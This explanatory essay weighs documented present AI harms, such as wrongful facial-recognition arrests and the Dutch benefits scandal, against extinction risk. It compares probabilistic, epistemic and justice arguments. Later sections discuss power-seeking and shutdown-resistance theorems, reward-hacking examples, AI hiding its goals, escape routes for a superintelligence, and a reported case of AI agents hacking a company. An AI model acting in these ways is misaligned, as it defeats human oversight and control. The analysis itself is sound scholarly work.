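# Three grounds for putting present AI harms before extinction risk: low probability, no usable estimate, and justice

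## What the dispute over present and future AI harms is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already help police forces pick out suspects, tax offices look for fraud and insurers decide on care. Innocent people have lost their homes, jobs and freedom because of some of these uses. Some leading AI researchers also warn that far more capable systems could one day kill all or nearly all of humanity. Money, public attention and lawmakers' time are limited, and since 2023 researchers, company heads and their critics have argued publicly over which of the two problems should take priority.

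### Harms that AI already causes

Present AI harms are those that AI systems already cause or contribute to, such as wrongful arrests, wrongful refusals of care or benefits, and discrimination. "Contribute to" is more accurate for most documented cases, because a police officer or civil servant usually acted on the system's output and could have checked it.

The arrest of Jalil Richardson is an example of a present AI harm. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from a stranger in a parking lot and later learned it was stolen. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through facial recognition software, which compares a face with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches. The software returned Richardson as an 85 per cent match, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). He lived 400 miles away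 in North Carolina, and his time cards put him at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, and he says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that facial recognition was the deciding factor. The only other step on record was a photo lineup, which is weak protection after a false match. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has sued over an earlier arrest that followed a face search by the same office, explains that the software picks out an innocent person because he resembles the culprit. Police then fill the rest of the lineup with people who resemble him rather than the culprit, so the witness naturally points to him.

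Nobody knows how many people police have wrongfully arrested because of false facial recognition matches. In spring 2026, Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* counted 14 in the United States since 2019, and by June the count in the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) had reached 15. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives a lower figure of at least nine documented cases as of March 2026, and notes that such errors are "as much human as machine". These counts include only publicly known cases and probably run low, because they leave out defendants who never learn how police found them. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited.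 According to Yu and Wessler, the police hid their use of the software from the court that issued the warrant.

Most of the people on it are Black, and several studies have found that the software produces more false matches for people of colour. The gap may be narrowing. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups in government tests, and that the man in that lawsuit is white. The law is still developing. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a wrongful-arrest suit against a detective to proceed and held that the Constitution forbids an arrest on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

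In a far larger case, for more than a decade the Dutch tax office wrongly accused parents of cheating on childcare benefits and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, which sent many into bankruptcy, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). The accusations often began with an algorithm that the office used to profile claimants, and in many cases staff did not check them properly, according to NL Times' *Over 68,000 people come forward as victims of benefits scandal*. Of the 68,376 people who came forward, officials had recognised 33,335 as victims by January 2024, after a first light check. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If NRC is right, the official totals greatly overstate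 the scandal, though thousands of parents were still wrongly accused.

Other harms are newer or harder to establish. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the chatbot Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 depicting children. The group classified a random sample of 20,000 images out of more than 4.6 million and scaled up the results, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). In the United States, the families of two dead patients accuse the insurer UnitedHealth of letting an algorithm cut off nursing care that doctors had ordered. The company calls the claim false, and a judge has ordered it to hand over a wide range of documents, according to Becker's' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Stanford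 HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) cites a public database that recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but the count doesn't measure how many people each incident hurt.

### Extinction risk

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all people. It does not include smaller catastrophes, such as a disaster that killed millions but left most of humanity alive.

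Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, set out the usual account of how AI could cause human extinction. Engineers do not know how to build AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Future systems may surpass people at persuasion, planning and inventing new technology, the abilities that gave humans power over other species. Competing companies and armies would have strong reasons to give such systems more and more work with less testing and supervision, until AI ran much of the economy, its management and its weapons. If the systems then pursued goals at odds with human interests, people might be unable to stop them and could end up powerless or dead. Unlike Richardson's arrest, which is a matter of record, this is a forecast, and people who have studied it closely disagree widely about how likely it is.

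### How the dispute took shape

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a "global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let experts who shared that concern see how many others did. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement does not mention harms already under way, but in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) the organisers call it crucial to address the negative impacts that people around the world already feel.

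Critics answered within hours. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that rapid progress might be making a rogue AI more likely, but denied that preventing one was therefore a global priority. They wrote that other risks from AI are as important and much more urgent. Existing systems already do concentrated harm and will worsen inequality, and governments and companies can use them to curb people's freedom. Society can act on those problems now, whereas runaway AI would still require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, as they thought most signatories would agree. They added that company heads who really believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut their data centres at once. They also warned that rules aimed at future rogue systems could strengthen the firms that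 had signed.

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, then doctoral students who had helped to draft the statement and gather signatures, replied in TIME later that year to the objection they had heard most often, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They called this a false choice because both problems have the same causes. One is that developers cannot reliably make a system do what they mean. For example, a US health system wanted to direct care to the patients who needed it most and used past spending to measure need. Institutions had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. The other cause is that competition and weak accountability push organisations to deploy systems before checking them. Brauner and Chan compared the situation with climate change, where governments have to deal with today's air pollution and disasters while trying to prevent worse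 weather later. They proposed measures meant to reduce both present and future harms, including independent audits of AI laboratories and public oversight of computing power, but conceded that work on the two sometimes differs.

The dispute was still going more than three years after the statement. *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills 2026), published on 2 November 2026, is an interview with Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who had just brought out a book on living with AI. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," he says, but he fears that if the public thinks of AI only as the thing that will kill us all, nobody will be able to discuss anything else about it. The other topics he lists are the effect on jobs, the damage to schools, and the chance to steer the technology towards better teaching and health care. Much of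 this is in the near future, not the present, and some of it concerns benefits that society might miss. In this debate, "present harms" therefore often includes whatever seems closer than extinction.

### Two research communities

The public argument draws on two groups of researchers who mostly work separately. AI ethics developed around questions of bias, fairness and accountability in systems already in use. AI safety began with worries about very powerful future systems, and its researchers turned those worries into technical problems, such as how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors.

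Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured how far apart AI ethics and AI safety research are. (Kasirzadeh also signed the 2023 statement.) They compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from journals, conferences and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers, up to July 2025. Words such as injustice, recourse and facial recognition appeared almost only in the ethics papers. Catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden flaw in a model, were safety topics. The two fields share some problems, including how to explain what a system is doing and how to design benchmarks that measure what they are meant to measure.

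A language model then scored every available paper on how far it discussed the other field's positions and how far it combined the concerns of both. By its scores, 95.4 per cent did little of either. Of the 163 papers that did more, 32 set out to reject the other side's framing, and ethics papers were over four times as likely to do this as safety papers. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was modest at first, and it improved partly because they revised their own judgements after reading the model's reasons. The broad result does not depend on borderline scores, however, since 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the pattern "disengagement", which suggests a refusal to talk, but the category would also include a paper on a narrow technical problem by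 someone with no view of the dispute.

Co-authorship is similarly divided. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two communities. They sorted papers and authors by keywords, which is a rough method, and found that about half of the authors with two or more papers had a mixed record, so the separation is less clean than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests. They call the critics' complaint the "distraction argument", which holds that concern with unlikely but enormous disasters draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that fall on marginalised communities today.

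### Probability, expected value and what "putting first" means

Much of the argument depends on probabilities, which are numbers between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain). Anyone can estimate the probability that a coin lands heads by tossing it many times and counting. Human extinction has never happened, so a probability for it expresses how confident a person is, given the available evidence. One point of dispute is whether anyone can reasonably give such a number.

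Expected value is a way to compare options whose results are uncertain. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue attempt with one chance in ten of saving 2,000 people, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 200 lives, even though it will never save exactly 200.

Suppose a fund can pay for only one of two programmes. The first audits AI systems in use and will certainly save 100 lives. The second funds research that removes one ten-thousandth of the extinction risk, whatever its size, so its value depends on that risk. If the chance of extinction is 1 in 100, the research lowers it by one in a million. With about eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If the chance is one in a million, the same research saves less than one life in expectation. These figures are invented and leave out future generations,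 whom some people would also count.

Putting present harms first means giving them the larger or earlier claim on money, attention and law when not everything can be done. The fund would do so by choosing the audits, and a parliament would do so by regulating facial recognition before more advanced systems. People can take this position and still think extinction is possible and worth some effort to prevent. Lazar and colleagues wanted extreme risks to remain part of the conversation without dominating it. The signatories of 2023 asked for extinction risk to be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, and did not rank it above present harms. People who put present harms first give different reasons. Some hold that extinction from AI is very unlikely. Some hold that nobody can estimate its probability and that the risk therefore deserves no weight. Others hold that the people AI already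 harms, many of them marginalised, have the stronger moral claim whatever the probability.

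## Three separate arguments for putting present harms first

Writing out the premises of each of these three arguments helps, because people who argue about AI often leave the most contested step unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and their premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. The speakers stated more than 90 per cent of their factual claims and forecasts outright, but left 42.5 per cent of their value judgements for the models to infer. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

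Each premise is a matter of fact, a rule for deciding, or a moral claim. A matter of fact is something that evidence could in principle settle, including forecasts and claims about cause and effect. A rule for deciding tells people what to do once they have the facts. A moral claim concerns what people owe one another. Koçak and colleagues, who sort premises more finely, point out that data and tests can settle disputes about facts and causes, while more information is unlikely to settle a dispute about values. Rules for deciding are harder to classify this way, because no experiment can refute one, but people can reject one that gives absurd results in other cases.

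### The arguments step by step

The probabilistic ground is as follows:

1. AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. (Fact)
2. At so low a probability, effort spent on present harms has a higher expected value than the same effort spent on extinction risk. (Fact, given a decision about whose lives count)
3. When two uses of money, attention or law compete, the one with the higher expected value should come first. (Rule for deciding)
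4. Effort on extinction risk comes at the expense of present harms. (Fact: the trade-off premise)
5. Therefore present harms should come first.

Comparing expected values involves a moral choice, because the result can change if people count future generations. But most of the public argument is about how likely extinction is. A common reason for fearing extinction is that an AI system with almost any goal would seek power to help it reach that goal, and would disempower humanity along the way. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) gives sceptics some support by examining the leading defences of this thesis and arguing that none establishes it in a form strong enough to justify the fear.

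If he is right, one argument for a high probability of extinction fails, but that doesn't show the probability is very low. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to extinction that doesn't depend on machines seeking power. It runs through accidents and deliberate misuse, such as a group using AI to design a deadly pathogen.

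The epistemic ground starts from ignorance:

1. Nobody can estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction. (Fact)
2. If nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, claims about it deserve no weight in decisions about money, attention or law. (Rule for deciding)
3. People can document present harms, which therefore do deserve weight. (Fact)
4. Effort on extinction risk comes at the expense of present harms. (Fact: the trade-off premise)
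5. Therefore present harms should come first.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a usable estimate of extinction risk. They say forecasters have no comparable past events to count, no reliable theory to calculate from and no way to prove their skill at this kind of question. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work, but think governments should not base policy on them. They mainly argue against restrictions on AI development, so anyone who uses their claim to rank present harms first is going beyond their argument.

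Price (2024), also a philosopher, accepts in *Big bang, low bar* that no reliable estimate exists but rejects the rule that the risk then deserves no weight. He argues that the probabilities used in managing risks are often imprecise and contested, and that decision-makers must use them whenever they cannot avoid a choice. His own rule is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

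The justice ground does not depend on the probability of extinction at all:

1. AI systems already harm people, many of them marginalised. (Fact)
2. These people have a stronger moral claim to help than anyone has to protection from extinction by AI, whatever its probability. (Moral claim)
3. When a fund or government cannot meet every claim, it should meet the stronger one first. (Rule for deciding)
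4. Effort on extinction risk comes at the expense of present harms. (Fact: the trade-off premise)
5. Therefore present harms should come first.

Versions of the moral argument differ over why people already harmed have the stronger claim. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, base theirs on the history of racism. They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro object that, on this reasoning, harm to one group, such as Black people, never counts as existential. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, they argue that Western thought has long treated the white, well-off man as if he were all of humanity, and that the damage done to Black people is itself catastrophic.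 Much of this dispute concerns whose losses count and what should be called "catastrophic", questions that no estimate of extinction risk could resolve.

### The trade-off premise

All three arguments depend on the trade-off premise. If a government could fully fund everything worth doing about both problems, an official could accept every other premise and still have no reason to hold back work on extinction risk.

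A single fund with a fixed budget has less to spend on present harms if it spends more on extinction risk. For a whole society, the tradeoff is a causal claim that talk of extinction, and work on it, leaves less money, attention and law for present harms. Roytburg and Miller call the feared result "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until somebody has dealt with speculative future risks.

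Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the part of the claim that concerns public opinion. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses beforehand. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, which they rated as more likely than catastrophe throughout. The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where the catastrophe headlines lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point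 scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result.

The experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines, not budgets or laws. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, similarly concludes that the result counts against the idea that such discussion simply distracts individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

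Evidence about institutions is more mixed. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for the usual reasons for thinking that talk of extinction diverts effort, including that it attracts investment to AI companies and draws politicians' attention to future systems. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, but they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The researchers concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction. Their evidence on politics comes from 2024 and before, and one of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute.

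Silva and Oduro think that politics has since shifted from harms that affect the public now towards catastrophic risks, and they cite 2025 documents from the governors' offices of California and New York as signs of this. They also used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten research conferences. Safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of the papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025 and overtook ethics research. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. These figures can't show whether safety research took people or money from ethics research.

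Their evidence about companies is more directly relevant to practice. Leading AI developers publish frameworks that commit them to extra precautions once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Silva and Oduro point out that most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but have no threshold for racial discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. The frameworks influence which tests companies build, and those tests influence which research gets funded. But the documents don't show whether companies would have set thresholds for discrimination if they had never worried about extinction.

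However, none of the three arguments depends on extinction risk drawing attention away from present harms across society as a whole. Anyone dividing up a single budget or parliamentary session faces a trade-off, even if public concern about both problems is rising. Price accepts that limited time and money force choices, but he thinks this is a reason to study near and distant risks together, since separate specialists may waste effort.

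### Three officials and one fund

The fund described earlier has to choose between audits and extinction research. Suppose the audits, Programme A, check the algorithms that decide who receives medical care, so the 100 lives they save are those of patients the algorithms would wrongly refuse. The research, Programme B, still removes one ten-thousandth of the extinction risk. The example assumes that the trade-off premise is true. Three officials, Petra, Emil and Judith, each vote for Programme A.

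Petra votes on probabilistic grounds. She puts the chance of extinction at one in five million, so Programme B would save about a sixth of one life in expectation. Emil votes on epistemic grounds. He thinks nobody can estimate the risk, so he gives Programme B no weight and counts only the 100 lives the other programme would save. Judith votes on grounds of justice. The algorithms are wronging poor patients now, and she thinks the fund owes these patients help before it spends money on anything else.

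Changing one fact at a time, with everything else as it was, separates the three reasons.

First, suppose that a method all three officials trust puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent. Programme B would then lower the chance of extinction by one in 50,000, saving 160,000 lives in expectation. Petra switches to Programme B. She still follows the same rule, but the probability she had used was wrong. Her vote depends on whether the risk is above or below the break-even probability, at which both programmes would save the same number of lives in expectation.

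Emil's objection no longer applies, because somebody can now estimate the risk. He still needs a way to use the estimate before he has a reason to choose Programme B. If he compares expected values, as Petra does, he switches too. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that a sound estimate could matter this much. They write that a 10 per cent chance over a few decades would "obviously be high enough for the issue to be a top priority". They call their objection empirical and accept that forecasts could in theory improve, though they do not expect it.

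Judith still votes for Programme A. Her moral claim was that the patients come first whatever the probability, so the new estimate does not affect it. An opponent could object that the eight billion people at risk include those patients, but would still have to argue that the claim itself is wrong.

Suppose instead that the trusted method puts the risk at one in a million. Programme B would then save 0.8 of a life in expectation. Petra and Judith keep their votes, even though the risk is five times what Petra had thought. Emil can no longer argue that the risk deserves no weight because nobody can estimate it. He may still vote for Programme A, but only by using Petra's argument, so a higher estimate could change his mind.

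Price would not ignore a risk of one in a million. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might wipe out the species. The one-in-a-million estimate is ten times higher. But taking the risk seriously does not commit anyone to funding this particular research, because Programme B removes so little of the risk.

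Finally, suppose that the risk is as uncertain as it was at the start, but the patients turn out to be well-off. Programme A still saves 100 lives. Petra and Emil have no reason to reconsider, because neither of their arguments depends on who the patients are. Judith's argument becomes weaker, though it may not fail entirely, since an insurer that wrongly refuses care to a rich patient still wrongs that patient. She loses most of her argument if she favoured the patients because they were disadvantaged, but much less if she favoured them because an institution had wronged them.

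| Change of fact | Petra (probabilistic ground) | Emil (epistemic ground) | Judith (justice ground) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Votes for A | Votes for A | Votes for A |
| A trusted method puts the risk at 20 per cent | Switches to B | Switches to B, if he compares expected values | Keeps A |
| A trusted method puts the risk at one in a million | Keeps A | Loses his reason, but may keep A on the probabilistic ground | Keeps A |
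| The people harmed now are well-off | Keeps A | Keeps A | Has a weaker reason for A |

### Why the officials agree on little else

Petra and Emil contradict each other, since Petra claims to know that the risk is tiny and Emil denies that anyone can know this. If Emil is right, Petra has no basis for her figure of one in five million, but if her figure is sound, Emil is wrong to give the risk no weight. They could vote together for years without noticing this disagreement, as long as the fund offers only these two programmes.

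Petra, Emil and Judith would no longer all agree if the fund had to choose between the audits and an asteroid defence that would save 1,000 lives in expectation. Petra would choose the asteroid defence. Emil could too, since he objects only to risks that nobody can estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by observing thousands of small impacts and working out how often larger ones should happen. Judith would still put the patients first.

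The officials would also disagree about audits with uncertain benefits. In the example, Programme A saves exactly 100 lives, but real evidence on present harms is patchier, and counts of wrongful arrests, for instance, are incomplete. If nobody could estimate how many lives the audits would save, Petra would make her best guess and compare it with the alternative. Emil would have trouble explaining why he should give weight to an unknown benefit when he gave none to an unknown risk. Judith could support the audits without a figure, as long as she was confident that the algorithms were wronging patients.

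Petra may have more in common with some of her opponents than with Judith. Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The study compared hopeful guests with worried ones and did not look at how they would rank present harms against extinction. Petra would disagree in the same way with a colleague who votes for Programme B because he puts the risk at 20 per cent. Petra and this colleague use the same rule, count the same lives and would change their votes on the same evidence. Judith votes with Petra but rejects her rule, and would not vote for Programme B however high the estimated risk.

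## The argument from low probability

Anyone who puts present harms first because extinction is very unlikely needs reasons to think the probability is low and a way to tell whether it is low enough to justify that priority. Most published reasons are either doubts that AI systems would try to take power from people or obstacles that a hostile system would face.

### Would AI systems seek power?

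Thorstad starts from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who makes six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the goals people want will be much harder to build than misaligned ones, whose goals clash with human interests but which still look attractive to use.
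4. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that matter greatly.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

People could lose power permanently and still survive, so extinction by this route is at most as likely as all six claims being true, and probably less likely.

Thorstad traces claims 3 and 4 to instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, and distinguishes three versions of it. In the weakest, things such as money and power would help agents reach many goals. In a stronger version, many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. In the strongest, agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's argument needs the strongest version, but Thorstad finds that writers on the subject usually state only the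 weakest. He writes that money would help him reach many of his own goals, and he hopes to be paid every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Defenders of the strongest version say that training could produce systems with no such scruples. Developers often reward a system for something that only approximates what they want. One agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. A goal that served well in training can also go wrong elsewhere. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests once keys were plentiful. A capable system might also hide its real goals. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen, but replies that many of the examples involve very simple systems and that none comes close to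 a willingness to disempower humanity. He argues that language models understand much of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

That test is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer to a hypothetical question and still behave badly when it is working towards a goal. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked another company to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But hacking one company falls far short of disempowering humanity, so Thorstad's point about degree still holds.

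Other defenders have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorem in 2021. They define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the many goals it might have:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current position and R(s) is the reward for being there. V* is the highest total reward the agent could collect from that point on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E means the average over possible rewards. The fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

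As a simplified example of how the proof works, suppose an agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or stay on and settle in any of three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six, so in the other 18 an agent that cares about where it ends up does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conjecture that such agents would resist shutdown and gather resources at the expense of others.

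One of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem concerns keeping options open. An agent that wants to save the whales would also seek "power" in this sense, which doesn't tell us how much harm it would accept along the way.

Thorstad also shows that the same counting can favor harmless behavior. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, which he calls Dreamland. If Dreamland has ten states, the highest reward falls inside it in ten cases out of 13, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to go there. Someone could object that a clever agent would see that the ten harmless states amount to one, but this objection abandons the counting on which the original result depends.

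Thorstad's last objection is that counting possible goals reveals little about which goals training will produce. His analogy is that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and listing dozens of worse things he might do to her does not make him more likely to do them.

One reply is that Carlsmith's argument needs only some misaligned systems to seek power, whereas Thorstad asks whether a wide range of intelligent agents would. If companies ran millions of systems, a very small share with dangerous goals might be enough. A sceptic can answer that nobody has shown this share is above zero, and that people and other AI systems might stop a few rogue ones. On priorities, Thorstad concludes only that doubts like his may make other causes, such as poverty and global health, relatively more attractive.

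### Physical limits and checkpoints

In July 2023, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, argued that even an AI that wanted to destroy humanity would lack the means to do so for the foreseeable future. Three of the four researchers are from Montreal universities and one is from Google. They do not call extinction impossible, and they assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence, meaning an AI better than people at almost any mental task, can exist.

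They begin with the ways one species has wiped out another: competing with it for resources, hunting or overconsuming it, and changing its environment. They argue that none of these applies to current AI. People supply AI with its energy, chips and networks, and it could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centre construction were all automated. Until then, they think, a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would need people as much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. AI could kill on a huge scale if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build such weapons and hand over control. Its effect on the climate depends on how much AI infrastructure people choose to build.

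At each of these steps, people could see the danger and intervene. Richards and colleagues conclude that humanity would know in advance if extinction were becoming a realistic threat, which is a reason to deal with present harms now and reconsider later.

The dependence argument assumes that the AI wants to survive and plans accordingly. A group that used AI to design a pathogen, or a system that placed no value on its own survival, would not need working power stations afterwards. A system that relied on human labour would have reason to keep the workers it needed alive, but they might be a small part of humanity.

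Swoboda and colleagues separate the checkpoints that come before a superintelligence exists from those that come after, and think the later ones would probably fail. They argue that such a system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons facilities and keep copies of itself in many places so that nobody could switch it off. These abilities follow largely from their definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain. Richards and colleagues could answer that a system able to hack and persuade would still need human workers to mine copper and run chip factories. Much then depends on how long it could keep them working for it.

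Swoboda and colleagues find it more promising to stop before anyone builds a superintelligence, but this requires people to recognise the danger and cooperate. AI models have gained new abilities without warning, and methods for looking inside them can give plausible but misleading results. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

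Events since then make their pessimism less convincing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, and that the company had already withheld a model voluntarily. The institute's median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. However, the American order came after the models were released, and restricting access to a product does not stop a company from developing the next one.

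People can also disagree about checkpoints because they have different dates in mind. In September 2026, Business Today reported that two contributors to *MIT Technology Review* disagreed. One saw no realistic way for AI with present-day capabilities to kill everyone. The other pointed out that some developments once dismissed as speculative had become more plausible. Both could be right, because a forecast for this century also has to cover systems that nobody has built yet.

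### Forecasts of extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. News reports sometimes quote the tournament incompletely. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, for instance, gives the chance as near 3 per cent and omits the superforecasters' figure. Both groups answered before the release of ChatGPT, so their estimates may not reflect what they think now.

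Newer surveys of researchers have produced higher estimates, but of a broader risk. The research group AI Impacts asks for the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90 per cent of those answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. AI Impacts published its next round in September 2026, with answers from December 2024. The median had doubled to 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and about a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 25 per cent or more.

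AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a 10 per cent response rate. Nobody knows whether those who replied are more worried than those who didn't. The sample also probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, on the 2023 round, draws attention to effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources for the greatest benefit and increasingly treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four different wordings in 2023 produced medians of 5 per cent or, in one case, 10 per cent. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the movement's views slanted the questions, but it doesn't show whether the people who answered were typical.

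Estimates also depend heavily on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate between 40 and 60 per cent, on a question adapted from AI Impacts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them knew little about the core concepts of AI safety. Some low estimates may therefore come from people who have not considered the arguments. But people who already find the risk plausible are also more likely to study it, so their familiarity with the arguments may not be what made them worried.

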